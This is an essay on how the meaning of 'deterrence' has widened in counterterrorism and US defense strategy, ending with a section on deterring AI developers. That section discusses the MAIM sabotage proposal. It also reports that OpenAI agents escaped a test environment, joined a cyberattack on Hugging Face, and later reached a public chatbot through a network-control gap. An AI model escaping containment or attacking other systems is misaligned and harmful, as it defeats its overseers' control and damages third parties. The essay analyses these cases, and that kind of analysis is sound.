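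Wilner has also applied the idea to propaganda and disinformation, in what he calls a speculative exercise. For example, he suggests publicizing the hidden wealth of autocrats who claim to oppose corruption, in order to discredit them. He cites James Pamment and Henrik Agardh-Twetman, who treat public denunciation, including humor and internet memes, as deterrence. He also cites Cees van Doorn and Theo Brinkel, who studied the Dutch trial of men suspected of helping to shoot down Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 in 2014 and argued that it deters by delegitimization, because every detail it makes public discredits Russian accounts of the disaster. The trial could plausibly make those accounts less convincing, but this is refutation. Someone who stops repeating a lie because nobody believes it has learned that it doesn't work, which is at most a distant form of deterrence by denial.

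### What Knopf welcomed and what he found missing

The political scientist Jeffrey Knopf (2008) noted in *Wrestling with Deterrence* that most scholars of international relations followed Morgan in defining deterrence as a threat of military retaliation meant to prevent a military attack. He thought the definition should allow for non-nuclear and even non-military forms. He defined deterrence as preventing an action by leading another actor to expect bad results from it. He suggested adding adjectives, such as "classical" for Morgan's version, so that readers would know which definition a writer meant.

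Knopf's definition is broader than Morgan's, but it still has limits. It would cover the leader who cancels an attack for fear of losing donors, if the government had created that fear. But it would exclude the carrier who decides that killing is wrong and a cell that can't find a carrier, because neither is held back by an expectation of bad results.

In *Terrorism and the Fourth Wave in Deterrence Research*, Knopf (2010) reviewed the scholarship that followed September 11. He found surprising agreement that deterrence could still help against terrorism, though nobody expected it to work every time. Indirect deterrence, denial and delegitimization had attracted the most attention. Scholars disagreed most about whether to threaten retaliation against the societies that terrorists claim to represent.

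He asked for more empirical tests of these proposals and more attention to the trade-offs between them. For example, a government that threatens to retaliate against a whole society will find it harder to convince that society that the terrorists are the ones in the wrong. More than a decade later, Wilner could name only three empirical studies of delegitimization, including his own work with Long, which examined a single organization.

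### From "tailored" to "integrated" deterrence

American officials also used the word broadly. According to Knopf, the Defense Department officially defined deterrence as "the prevention from action by fear of the consequences", which need not be military. He found that some doctrine used the word even more loosely, as "virtually synonymous with any defensive or preventive measure". Of the 22 Bush administration strategy documents he identified on terrorism, weapons of mass destruction, hostile states or homeland security, all but one included deterrence as part of American strategy, even though Bush had said in 2002 that it meant nothing against terrorist networks.

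Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld combined several different effects when he sought a measure of progress in the war on terrorism. In an October 2003 memo, he asked his top aides whether the United States was "capturing, killing or deterring and dissuading" more terrorists each day than radical clerics were recruiting. Officials could try to count the people captured or killed, but nobody had a count of those deterred, so the total could not be calculated.

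In 2006 the Pentagon adopted "tailored deterrence", which meant designing different threats for different adversaries. This restored some attention to the adversary being threatened, though Knopf worried that too many separate messages would make the overall threat less clear.

The next official term, "integrated deterrence", was broader. Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin promoted it in 2021 as a combination of technology, military methods and capabilities that would make any adversary hesitate. The Biden administration used the term in three major documents in 2022, but Larsen and Wirtz (2025), in *Obstacles to Integrating Deterrence*, found that its scope varied among them. The National Defense Strategy treated it largely as a military task that also involved allies. The National Security Strategy called for the whole government to take part, using tools that included diplomacy, intelligence,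 economic measures and military aid.

The National Security Strategy defined deterrence in a fairly traditional way, as convincing potential adversaries that the costs of hostile acts would outweigh the benefits. Sanctions, arms for an ally and a diplomatic warning can all contribute to one threat without stretching that concept. Officials stretch it when they count every use of those tools as deterrence, including uses that don't make clear what to avoid or what will follow. Larsen and Wirtz asked whether the term also included compelling, persuading and cajoling an adversary, and whether it was aimed at Russia, China, attacks on allies or "anything involving an adversary's decisionmaking".

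Some agencies suspected the Pentagon of trying to take over their work. Larsen and Wirtz write that by the end of the Biden administration, no person or office was responsible for integrating deterrence. They still thought the idea was sound, because the United States faced several adversaries at once and needed to coordinate its responses.

Kathleen McInnis defended the term on different grounds in *‘Integrated Deterrence’ Is Not So Bad* (2022), published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. She pointed out that Cold War deterrence had always depended on more than weapons. Moscow and America's allies studied military exercises, political statements and involvement in distant wars to judge whether Washington would really risk New York to save Paris. She thought the new term was a useful reminder of this, and that the Pentagon's everyday usage was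 the bigger problem. Officials used "deterrence" to mean nuclear forces, a condition that troops could establish by arriving somewhere, or a justification for a budget, so the same word stood for the goal, the method and the resources.

*Bad Idea*, a CSIS opinion article, counted 167 uses of "deterrence" in the 80 pages of the 2022 National Defense Strategy and two related reviews. It objected that deterrence can only prevent unwanted behavior, while Russia and China were already changing the status quo. It called for a strategy of "integrated influence" that also included compellence and persuasion. Davis and Jenkins had proposed much the same approach to terrorism twenty years earlier.

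Integrated deterrence was mainly about China and Russia, but Sin applied it to terrorism in 2024. He thought getting a group to abandon violence altogether would require an integrated strategy that, despite being called deterrence, consisted mostly of incentives, backed by some threat of punishment.

In May 2025, Larsen and Wirtz expected the second Trump administration to distance itself from the term and either repackage the idea or invent a more appealing name. Officials still use the broader word "deterrence". The Pentagon's January 2026 National Defense Strategy made deterring China one of its four priorities.

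The table compares the extensions with the four parts of the narrow definition. Writers loosened the threat more often than any other part.

| Extension | Threat | Known recipient | Retained choice | Weighing of cost and gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influence | Absent from co-opting, rewards and persuasion | Kept in most forms | Lost by a group that force has crushed, kept by onlookers | Loosened, since persuasion can appeal to values |
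| Indirect deterrence | Kept | Loosened, since the recipient is not the attacker | Kept by the third party, sometimes lost by the attacker | Kept by the third party |
| Resilience as denial | Loosened, since preparations for recovery threaten nobody | Loosened | Kept | Kept |
| Cumulative deterrence | Loosened, since force comes first | Kept | Loosened, since each round removes people | Kept by the survivors |
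| Rewards for restraint | Loosened, since a promise replaces or accompanies it | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| Delegitimization | Loosened | Loosened, since the message goes to a whole public | Kept, unless the group runs out of recruits | Kept by leaders who fear losing support, loosened for people who change their beliefs |
| Integrated deterrence | Kept in the definition, loosened when any diplomacy or aid counts | Loosened, since the documents leave unclear whom it should deter | Kept | Kept in the definition |

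## Does the wider meaning help or make the claim untestable?

A broader definition of deterrence can be useful, because a ministry that thinks only about threats might overlook a preacher who could talk a bomber out of an attack. But if "deterrence" can mean fear, persuasion or arrest, an official's claim that deterrence stopped an attack may be true in one sense and false in another, and nobody can check it without knowing which sense the official meant.

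### Ten attacks, counted four ways

Suppose ten groups in one country planned attacks last year and none carried one out. Unusually, investigators know why in every case. Two groups gave up because they feared punishment, and two because they expected to fail. Two stopped believing the attack was justified after the government helped spread a sermon against it. The police arrested three groups. The last group couldn't get the materials it needed because the only supplier it knew had gone out of business.

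| What counts as deterrence | Attacks credited to it, out of ten |
|---|---|
| Fear of punishment | 2 |
| Fear of punishment or expected failure | 4 |
| Any change of mind that the government helped bring about | 6 |
| Any such change of mind, plus arrests | 9 |

President Bush's definition at West Point would give the first total, and the definition most strategists have used since Snyder would give the second. Including Wilner's deterrence by delegitimization raises the total to six. The 2025 Israeli study that called incarceration a deterrent used the word broadly enough to raise it to nine. The share credited to deterrence rises from 20 to 90 percent, although the facts about the groups stay the same.

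All four totals are correct under their own definitions, but the larger ones are easy to misread. A finance minister who hears that deterrence stopped nine attacks in ten may assume the plotters feared punishment and fund harsher sentences, which could have influenced only a few of these groups. The widest total can also hide a change. If nobody feared punishment next year but the police arrested five groups instead of three, the number deterred by punishment would fall from two to zero, while the widest total would stay at nine.

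If investigators knew only about the three arrests, fear of punishment or failure could have held back anywhere from zero to seven groups. An official who counted arrests as deterrence could still report three successes immediately.

### Sartori's ladder

Sartori (1970), in *Concept Misformation in Comparative Politics*, explained how scholars can extend a concept to new cases without emptying it of meaning. Political scientists had begun to use a Western vocabulary to compare countries all over the world, and Sartori expected the number of states to reach 150 soon, up from about 80 in 1946. Many had made their terms vaguer until they fit every country, which he called the line of least resistance.

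Sartori distinguished a word's extension, the things it applies to, from its intension, the properties something must have for the word to apply. A scholar who wants to cover more cases should openly drop some of those properties and, where possible, use a more general word. In an example Sartori took from the sociologist Neil Smelser, "civil service" doesn't fit a society without a formal state, "administration" fits more societies, and "staff" fits more still. Each word requires less than the one before, but what it does require remains clear. Mair (2008) compares this to lightening a concept so that it can travel farther. By contrast, a scholar who stretches a concept keeps the old word and leaves it unclear which properties still matter.

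Sartori called the range from specific to general words a ladder of abstraction. For the ten attacks, "deterrence by punishment" would be near the bottom. "Deterrence" is more general because it also includes fear of failure. "Influence" doesn't require a threat, so it includes the sermon. "Prevention" doesn't require attackers to make a decision at all, so it includes the arrests. The ministry could then report that it prevented nine attacks, four by deterrence, two by persuasion and three by arrest. It would get credit for everything it did without counting arrested attackers as people who had changed their minds.

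Sartori also wanted scholars to be able to say what a concept excludes. His example was a theory that explained politics through the activity of groups but never specified what was not a group, so researchers were bound to find groups wherever they looked. If a concept excludes nothing, finding that it applies provides no information.

A wide meaning of deterrence can make a claim about it untestable. If fear, failure, lost belief, arrest and bad luck all count as deterrence, then deterrence explains every attack that doesn't happen, and no evidence about the plotters could show otherwise. Researchers could still compare places or periods with and without a policy to test whether it reduced attacks, but they could no longer ask whether it worked through deterrence or something else.

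The adviser who gave deterrence and imprisonment about a 45 percent chance each could claim about 90 percent confidence in deterrence by counting imprisonment as a form of it, without learning anything new.

Broad categories also make records less informative. Sartori described concepts as containers for data, and thought it safer for researchers to draw too many distinctions than too few. A researcher with separate figures for punishment, expected failure, lost belief and arrest can add them to get a total of nine attacks, but can't recover those figures from the total alone, because there are 220 ways to divide nine attacks among four causes. Crenshaw and her colleagues' category of "failed" plots has this defect.

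### What kind of concept is deterrence?

Sartori's method assumes that everything a word applies to shares the same defining properties. Collier and Mahon (1993), in *Conceptual "Stretching" Revisited*, replied that this isn't true of some useful concepts. They accepted his ladder as a benchmark but thought scholars could apply it too strictly.

One exception is what the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein called family resemblance. Relatives may look alike even though no single feature appears in all of them. Collier and Mahon imagined six cases and six attributes, with each case lacking a different attribute. A scholar who starts with one case and drops whatever attribute the next one lacks will have none left by the sixth. She may then abandon the concept, even though any two cases share four attributes.

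Another exception is a radial category, which has a central example and variants that share only some of its features. Collier and Mahon borrowed the linguist George Lakoff's example of a mother. The central example is a woman who provides half of a child's genes, gives birth to and raises the child, and is married to its father. A birth mother or a stepmother has only some of these features, yet people understand why both are called mothers. Collier and Mahon thought "democracy" worked similarly. Scholars could call a country an "electoral democracy" if it had competitive elections but lacked other democratic institutions, without claiming that it was fully democratic.

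"Deterrence" seems to mix an ordinary concept with a radial one. Nuclear deterrence and extended deterrence are ordinary subtypes, because each has all the parts of deterrence and adds something. Many of the extensions since 2001 instead keep some parts and loosen others. Family resemblance describes these extensions less well, because writers have loosened some parts more often than others. Most of the extensions weaken the threat, which suggests that they are variants of a central case that includes one. The recurring argument over what is "really" deterrence also fits a radial concept, since Collier and Mahon expected radial categories to cause such disputes.

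If deterrence is radial, an adjective can prevent confusion by showing readers that something is missing. "Electoral democracy" does this fairly well, but "cumulative deterrence" does it badly because its name doesn't show that the state uses force first. Wilner has since divided denial into three types. *Traditional Deterrence, Contemporary Insecurity*, published in *per Concordiam*, lists them as intra-conflict, cumulative and communicative denial. These names suggest when or how denial takes place, but not whether it still depends on an attacker's decision.

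Collier and Mahon wanted scholars to explain how a category's attributes belong together before keeping it, so a resemblance alone isn't enough. Most forms of deterrence have in common that the defender affects somebody's decision. The two groups that lost their belief share this with the groups that feared punishment, so a radial concept could cover six attacks in ten. The three arrested groups resemble the others only in not attacking, so counting them needs some other justification.

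### Three complaints about breadth

John Sawyer's chapter "Dissuasion by Denial in Counterterrorism", in Wilner and Wenger's *Deterrence by Denial* (2021), is the most direct criticism of how terrorism scholars use the word "deterrence". Richard Marsh explains its argument in a review of the book, also titled *Deterrence by Denial* and published by Air University Press. Sawyer divides efforts to prevent terrorist attacks or limit their harm into offense, defense and influence, and then divides influence into "bundling" and "dissuasion".

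Bundling ties the defender's response to what the other side does, as in "if you bomb the station, we will destroy your camps." Dissuasion changes how attackers see the existing situation. Guards who search every bag are an example of dissuasion, because they search regardless of what the attackers do. Sawyer therefore keeps "deterrence" for punishment and calls the guards' effect "dissuasion by denial". He considers the usual idea of deterrence by denial an "untenable and confusing mishmash" of bundling, dissuasion and offense.

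Trager and Zagorcheva's point that deterrence requires an offer gives Sawyer some support. A threat to destroy the camps implies that the government will spare them if the group holds back. The ministry makes no similar promise to send the guards home if nobody attacks. But the distinction is less clear from the plotters' side. They expect a bad result, whether a bombed camp or a failed mission, only if they attack. The guards also respond to what the plotters do, since they will stop a man only if he turns up with a bomb. Sawyer's terms are better at describing what defenders do than how attackers decide.

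In his review, Marsh criticizes Dima Adamsky's chapter on Israel for describing improvements in missile and civil defense without connecting them to any enemy decision to abandon an attack. When "denial" refers both to a defense and to the fear of failure it may cause, a description of the defense can look like evidence of deterrence. Marsh wanted longer case studies that explain why deterrence, rather than something else, shaped what happened.

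Zilincik and Sweijs (2023), in *Beyond deterrence*, discuss denial in several areas, including terrorism. They complain that "deterrence by denial" has become an umbrella term for actions that have little in common. They replace it with four ways of frustrating an enemy's military power, which they define broadly enough to include terrorist attacks. A government can remove the means to attack, for example by cutting off recruits, weapons or money. It can stop attackers on the way to a target, as airport controls do. It can make the attack itself harder with obstacles such as roadblocks. It can also reduce an attack's effects by teaching the public not to overreact.

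These methods work differently. Removing a group's weapons may leave it no choice about whether to attack, while teaching the public to stay calm leaves the group free to attack but makes success less valuable. Zilincik and Sweijs also argue that each method discourages people through a different emotion. Losing resources produces despondency, being blocked on the way to a target produces resignation, a harder fight produces fear, and an attack that achieves less than expected produces disappointment. They suggest that Soviet leaders ended the blockade of Berlin partly because they were disappointed that it wasn't working while planes supplied the city.

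Their proposal about emotions is also difficult to test. They say that fear can make an enemy hold back or attack sooner, and that being blocked can cause resignation or anger. If both results are possible, a test requires predicting when each will occur. They acknowledge that their article is exploratory and recommend experiments and detailed case studies.

Michael Rühle, a NATO official writing in a personal capacity, worries about "hybrid" threats such as disinformation and cyberattacks, not terrorism. He accepts in *In Defense of Deterrence* (2020) that deterrence can apply outside military affairs. But he thinks the newest research "stretches that concept beyond recognition" by expecting deterrence to stop everything from the cutting of undersea cables to fake news and hacked smartphones. With so many goals, deterrence is almost certain to fail somewhere.

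Suppose a government has a 95 percent chance of deterring each kind of hostile act for a year, and the outcomes are independent. If it tries to deter five kinds of act, it has a 77 percent chance of deterring all of them. If it tries to deter 20, the chance falls to 36 percent. It is then more likely than not to suffer a public failure, even though it is no worse at deterring any particular act.

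Rühle worries that deterrence will always fail, whereas Sartori's argument suggests that a stretched concept can never fail. Both can be right because they address different kinds of widening. Counting more of the reasons attacks don't happen as deterrence makes success easier to claim, but expecting deterrence to prevent more acts makes failure more likely. A government that widens the concept in both ways can claim success whenever nothing happens, while its critics can nearly always find a failure.

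Rühle also objects that a long list of possible punishments gives little indication of whether a government would use them. Closing a bank or expelling diplomats may harm the government more than a minor provocation justifies. Writing about nuclear policy, Schendzielorz argues in *Nuclear euphemisms* that governments now stretch the word "deterrence" to justify aggressive military action.

### The case for keeping the broad word

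Wilner does limit the concept by excluding defeat, because it leaves an adversary no choice. That rules out the three arrests and the missing supplier, so at most six of the ten attacks can count as deterred. His concept therefore passes Sartori's minimum test, because we can find an attack that failed to happen for a reason other than deterrence.

In his chapter for the book that Ouellet and colleagues edited, Wilner also lists necessary conditions for deterrence. The adversary must be rational enough to respond to threats, and both sides must have some preference for avoiding violence. The defender must communicate what it wants and appear able and willing to carry out its threats. These conditions rule out many cases and would help researchers decide where to look for evidence.

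Delegitimization doesn't fit well with the requirement that a government be able and willing to carry out a threat. A preacher can persuade a man that murder is wrong even if the government is neither. Wilner still calls this deterrence because the man made a choice, but that defines deterrence as changing someone's choice. On Sartori's ladder of abstraction, the word for that would be "influence".

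Sin defends the broad framework because of what it has taught researchers about terrorism. Cold War theorists thought mainly about territory, armies and nuclear weapons. Scholars who applied deterrence to terrorist groups had to ask what those groups valued, and found that it included popularity, prestige, unity and safe places to live. They also divided terrorism into recruitment, fundraising, training, buying weapons, planning and attack. The search for new ways to deter terrorists gave scholars a reason to study these things, though they could also have studied them under a narrow definition.

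Sin thinks the main problem is how people apply deterrence theory, not the theory itself. He asks defenders to specify the level at which they want to deter terrorism, the mechanism they will use and the outcome they want. "The guards deter terrorism" would fail this test. A better claim would specify one kind of target (stations), a mechanism (the guards' bag searches make groups expect failure) and an outcome (groups plan fewer attacks on stations). Evidence that groups never noticed the guards, or that they gave up because their leader died, would count against this claim. If a group moved its plot from a station to a shopping street, that would fit the claim but count against the broader claim that the guards reduced terrorism overall.

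The outcome needs to be defined with particular care because, as Sin points out, a group could give up terrorism either by turning to nonviolent politics or by attacking only legitimate military targets. His definition would count the second as insurgency rather than terrorism, so a government could report less terrorism while more of its soldiers died. He leaves such unintended consequences out of his analysis, but defining the outcome precisely, as he demands, would reveal them.

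His boundary between deterrence and incapacity is less precise. He shares Wilner's view of defeat but says deterring terrorism as a tactic means manipulating an adversary's "decision and/or capability" to carry out certain acts. A group that stops using bombs because its only bomb-maker is dead would meet that description without having decided anything. Removing "and/or capability" would solve the problem.

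### Where the two sides disagree

Sawyer, Wilner and Sin agree on more than their vocabulary suggests. All three write about influencing terrorists, and none treats killing or imprisoning terrorists as deterrence of those people, although Sin's definition is loosely worded. They disagree mainly about whether deterrence requires a threat. Sawyer requires the defender to link its response to the attacker's behavior, while Wilner and Sin would include persuasion, and Sin also includes rewards. For the ten attacks, the dispute is therefore whether deterrence stopped two, four or six of them. There is little scholarly support for counting nine.

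Whether deterrence includes persuasion is a choice about language, so no experiment could settle it. But evidence can show whether threats and persuasion work differently. A threat may stop working when the government can no longer carry it out, while someone who has come to believe that murder is wrong may hold back even if the police disappear. If so, treating both as deterrence would lead a government to make bad predictions, such as expecting its former enemies to attack again once it reduces its forces.

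The two sides also differ over how precise a term used in government needs to be. Milevski (2022), in *Conceptual Resilience Versus Social Utility in Strategic Thinking*, argues that a concept can be socially useful even when it is a poor tool for analysis. A fashionable term can attract attention, which even armed forces need. He thinks such terms often damage existing strategic theory, but he doesn't want to give up their benefits. His main example is "hybrid warfare".

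The word "deterrence" is socially useful in the same way. Rühle quotes the historian Lawrence Freedman, who thought governments like deterrence because they can present it as "defensive but not weak, and firm but not reckless". Calling a wave of arrests or a missile strike "deterrence" can make these actions sound equally restrained.

One defense of loose terms is that officials and scholars need definitions for different purposes. Bahenský (2025), in *Conceptual Quality in Security and Defence Practice*, discusses the analyst Canestaro's use of this argument about civil war. Scholars may need a fixed threshold, such as 1,000 deaths in a year, to build a dataset. Officials want a definition that helps them decide when to change policy, and it would be absurd for them to respond differently to 999 deaths and 1,001. Bahenský agrees that their definitions can differ, but says that both groups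 need concepts that describe events accurately and help them reason about causes.

He also doubts that governments can keep a slogan separate from their analysis. Once politicians call a threat "hybrid", people expect official strategies to use the term and the government to respond. Similarly, if a minister announced that the police had "deterred" nine attacks, her staff might have to write a deterrence strategy, find a way to measure deterrence and ask for money to produce more of it. If they measured it by the number of arrests, the government would be counting arrests as deterrence because of the minister's slogan.

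Bahenský's argument is convincing for claims about results. A promise in a speech to "deter our enemies" can be vague without doing much harm. But a claim in a budget request that a program deterred attacks is about cause and effect, and it needs to be as precise as a scholar's.

### Other words for the same things

Davis and Jenkins preferred the word "influence". Of the remedies, this is the closest to Sartori's advice, because it drops the requirement of a threat and changes the name to match. "Influence" also needs a boundary, since Davis and Jenkins stretched it to include crushing an enemy. If it is limited to changes in what people decide, it covers six of the ten attacks, and writers can still use "deterrence" for four of them.

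Sawyer's "dissuasion" has gained some official support outside counterterrorism. The Royal Australian Navy (2025) describes "dissuasion by denial" as a more nuanced term, because the main aim is to shape how a potential aggressor thinks. But American defense planners had already given "dissuasion" another meaning. *Dissuasion Strategy* (2006) describes it as a kind of "pre-deterrence" that discourages a rival from building a military capability. In that sense, a government would dissuade a group from recruiting a bomb-builder and, if that failed, deter it from using the bomb, whereas in Sawyer's sense, guards would dissuade a group that already had a bomb. The term is also confusing for French speakers, because *dissuasion* is their ordinary word for deterrence.

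Zilincik and Sweijs would study denial as a separate strategy, whether or not it deters anyone. A government could then judge a roadblock by how well it stops trucks, without guessing how many drivers it discouraged. But their version of denial is broad enough to include cutting off resources, blocking attackers and discrediting a group so that it loses recruits, so the term could cover as many as seven of the ten attacks. They also distinguish denial from decapitation, or attacking an enemy's leaders, yet they mention killing terrorist leaders when discussing how to remove an enemy's capabilities.

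| Remedy | How it would describe the ten attacks | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| "Influence" as the general term | Influence stopped six, including four by deterrence | It needs a rule that excludes force |
| "Dissuasion by denial" | Deterrence stopped two, and dissuasion by denial stopped two | "Dissuasion" already has another official meaning |
| Denial as a separate strategy | Denial stopped as many as seven | It moves the breadth from one word to another |
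| Adjectives added to "deterrence" | Deterrence by punishment, by denial and by delegitimization each stopped two | People may add up the three and drop the adjectives |

Rühle prefers "resilience" for most nonmilitary threats. He accepts that resilience can work as a kind of deterrence by denial, but it assumes that some attacks will succeed. A city can test whether its hospitals and power supply recover quickly after an attack, which is much easier than finding out who decided not to attack it.

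A new word may also fail to catch on. Collier and Mahon warned that technical terms can lose out to familiar ones, as "influence" largely lost out to "deterrence". Officials could avoid much of the argument by publishing the number of attacks stopped by each cause, including a separate category for unknown causes, which would probably be the largest in most countries.

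## What does this mean for claims about deterring AI developers?

Some writers hope that threats will keep governments and companies from taking dangerous steps with AI. When a developer slows down, someone can claim that a threat worked. In 2026 two leading American developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, delayed training new models. Both published their reasons, which terrorists who abandon a plot rarely do, but a company may prefer not to mention that it feared a lawsuit or a rival.

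### The claim that fear of sabotage holds states back

The boldest claim comes from *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), which argues that a state will refrain from racing for dominance through AI because it expects rivals to disable its project first. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without suffering a devastating one in return. The race is to build superintelligence, AI vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. Rivals would have reason to stop such a project because the state might use superintelligence to dominate everyone else, or lose control of it and endanger everyone.

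The possible attacks range from covert tampering to cyberattacks on a data center's cooling and, as a last resort, missile strikes. MAIM is mostly deterrence by denial, because it would work by making a state expect its AI project to fail. Hendrycks and colleagues add that rivals could threaten things unrelated to AI, which would be deterrence by punishment. If a company owns the project, the threat would have to either frighten the company itself or lead its government to restrain it.

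Hendrycks and colleagues are inconsistent about whether this is happening yet. They write in the abstract that MAIM "already describes" the position of the AI superpowers, in the executive summary that the world is "already approaching" such a condition, and in the introduction that it "could emerge." Only the first is a claim that deterrence works now. To support it, they would need to identify at least one state that could have made a bid for dominance, noticed the threat and held back because of it.

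They base their case instead on how easy sabotage would be. Insiders could corrupt training data, hackers could quietly degrade a model during training, and nobody can currently defend an above-ground data center against hypersonic missiles. An underground one could take three to five times as long to build, and the project could cost several hundred billion dollars. Their historical example is Stuxnet, malicious software that damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant. This makes a threat of sabotage believable. But Stuxnet was an act of sabotage rather than a threat, and Iran went on enriching uranium afterwards.

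"Superintelligence Strategy" also says that MAIM needs no long treaty negotiations, only that states recognize the situation they are in. A cabinet paper in which officials rejected a faster project because they expected a rival to disable it would be direct evidence of that recognition, and far more persuasive than any argument about missiles.

*Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) argues that MAIM depends on states watching their rivals' progress toward superintelligence, and that this is harder than Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge. The earlier notation shows why detection matters. Suppose a state values success at 100, must give up 40 to try, and has an 80 percent chance of succeeding if nobody interferes. If rivals would detect and disable nine such projects in ten, the chance falls to 8 percent and the expected gain to 8, which is less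 than 40, so the state holds back. If they would detect and disable only three in ten, the expected gain is 56 and the state goes ahead.

Hendrycks and colleagues think spying would be easy at most AI companies, because a single unknown flaw in a phone or an office chat program would be enough. They also suggest inspections, perhaps by AI systems that could check a data center without revealing its secrets. Wildeford is pessimistic about the whole scheme in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. Both views are forecasts, and neither shows whether any state is holding back today.

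Replying to the debate in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) made the claim more cautiously. They wrote that states would be inclined to sabotage threatening projects, and that with the right stabilizing measures this impulse "could be redirected" into deterrence. This is easier to defend than the claim in the abstract, but it describes a policy governments might adopt, so it is not evidence that AI projects are already restrained.

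### One project, four reasons for stopping

Suppose a government plans to train an AI system in June using hundreds of thousands of specialized chips, but by the end of the month it has no new system.

If a country has not completed an AI project, its officials may have cancelled it because they expected a rival to wreck it, which is deterrence. If they went ahead and the rival's hackers ruined the training, that is disruption. The project may never have started because other countries refused to sell the chips, which is incapacity. Or the country's own scientists may have convinced the head of government that nobody could control the result, which is a change of intent.

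Hendrycks and colleagues treat restrictions on chips separately from deterrence. They discuss export controls mainly as a way to keep dangerous AI from terrorists and small hostile states, and they write that deterrence constrains intent while nonproliferation limits capabilities. They distinguish less carefully between a project that officials cancelled out of fear and one that rivals wrecked. Both would fit their definition of MAIM, a deterrence regime in which rivals meet any bid for dominance with preventive sabotage. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49*, which summarizes the proposal, also pairs the two in a sentence about rivals who "threaten or employ" sabotage "to deter or disrupt" a project.

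The claim still passes Sartori's minimum test, because a bid that went ahead unharmed would count against it. But if a rival wrecked the June project, a supporter could say MAIM had worked, even though the threat had not deterred the government behind it. Anyone deciding whether to rely on threats would need to know how often rivals had to carry them out, since each attack on a data center could start a wider conflict.

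Secrecy makes the two even harder to tell apart. Training often goes wrong for ordinary reasons, which Hendrycks and colleagues count as an advantage because it gives saboteurs cover. But a government that blames a software bug for its failure has learned nothing about its rival's threats. Sabotage deters less the more secret it is, so they also want each side's readiness to use it to be common knowledge.

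In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, combines other items on the list. He wants the United States to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its export controls. The coordination would work partly by persuasion, and the controls by incapacity. If Chinese developers then fell further behind, it would be wrong to say that anyone had deterred them.

### Why OpenAI paused

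The pauses of 2026 concern a different act from the one MAIM is meant to prevent, which is a bid for world dominance. OpenAI stopped training models that it could not yet reliably contain. Even if we could prove that it did so out of fear, that would not show that states fear sabotage.

The first pause followed an attack in July 2026. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training a second time* that thousands of OpenAI's agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, broke out of the closed environment where the company was testing them, and that hundreds of them took part in a cyberattack on another AI company, Hugging Face. OpenAI discovered the attack on July 20 and paused training later that month for two weeks.

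OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 18, 2026) gives two reasons for slowing development: the Hugging Face attack and preliminary evidence that Astra, a model then in development, might be able to carry out cyberattacks at the level the company's own rules class as "Critical." OpenAI used the time to strengthen its test environments and extend its monitoring. It reported great cost and delays to its research, and its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) was still on hold.

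The attack explains the start of this pause better than Astra does. On July 30, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quoted OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying that the attack had forced a pause. OpenAI dates its judgment about Astra to August 7, though early evidence about Astra may still have added to the alarm.

The second pause began after another escape on September 20. An agent that was supposed to have no internet access reached a service that looks up web addresses and used it to send questions to a public chatbot. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) attributes this to a configuration error. In a technical report quoted by Kahn, OpenAI admitted "a gap in our controls over network restrictions" and said it would resume only after confirming that it had closed the gap and making further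 attempts to break its own defenses. By October 24, OpenAI had resumed training its most capable models, according to Reuters.

Fear of the law could have contributed to the second pause. *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) shows that the state had announced in August a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack, so OpenAI knew by September 20 that another escape might count against it. The subpoena came at the end of September, too late to have started the pause, and the state didn't sue until November.

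The July pause is some evidence that OpenAI would have stopped anyway, because it came before California announced any investigation. This evidence isn't conclusive, since a company whose software has just attacked another company can expect legal trouble before any announcement.

A comparison with Anthropic helps a little more. When OpenAI described its slowdown in August, Anthropic said that it did not need to slow down, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. Both companies are based in California and compete with the same rivals, so the pressures they share were not enough to cause a slowdown. OpenAI also had to deal with the Hugging Face attack. But the attack gave it reason to worry about both safety and prosecutors, and the comparison can't separate the effects of the two.

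People at OpenAI also seem to have become more worried about what they were building. Altman said he had felt the July attack "viscerally," and Leo Gao, a member of the technical staff, called for developers to coordinate a slowdown in order to survive. On September 7, about two weeks before the second escape, Willison (2026) quoted OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as calling the idea of racing ahead at all costs "absurd." Changed intent is the closest category for these pauses, although OpenAI still wanted to train the models and only postponed the training.

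Public statements like these can't settle whether fear of a penalty influenced the decision, because a company under investigation has reason to sound responsible either way. Suppose a company that feared a penalty would cite safety as its public reason 95 percent of the time, and a company without that fear would do so 99 percent of the time. An investigator who initially thought it 50 percent likely that fear of a penalty mattered would lower that to 49 percent after reading the announcement. An internal document from the week of the decision that gave legal risk as a reason would be far stronger evidence, like the cell leader's message to the bomb-builder.

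Rivalry mostly pushed the companies to go ahead. Axios compared their position to the prisoner's dilemma, where everyone would be better off if all held back, but each gains by going ahead whatever the others do. A company that stops while its competitors continue risks losing customers and staff. OpenAI stopped twice despite this pressure, so its concerns must have been serious.

### Why Anthropic waited

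On November 30, Anthropic announced that it had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model. In a passage of his essay quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei writes that the company postponed it by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment (how reliably it behaves as its developers intend) and the security of its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy). He says no incident prompted the delay.

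Of these cases, the concern about stolen weights comes closest to MAIM, because Hendrycks and colleagues list the theft of a rival's weights as a form of covert sabotage. Even if Anthropic held back because it feared a hostile state, as a supporter of MAIM might say, that would not be deterrence, which needs a threat that depends on what the other side does. A state that wants to steal Anthropic's weights will try whether the company trains its next model in November or in January. The company used the delay to improve its protection against theft.

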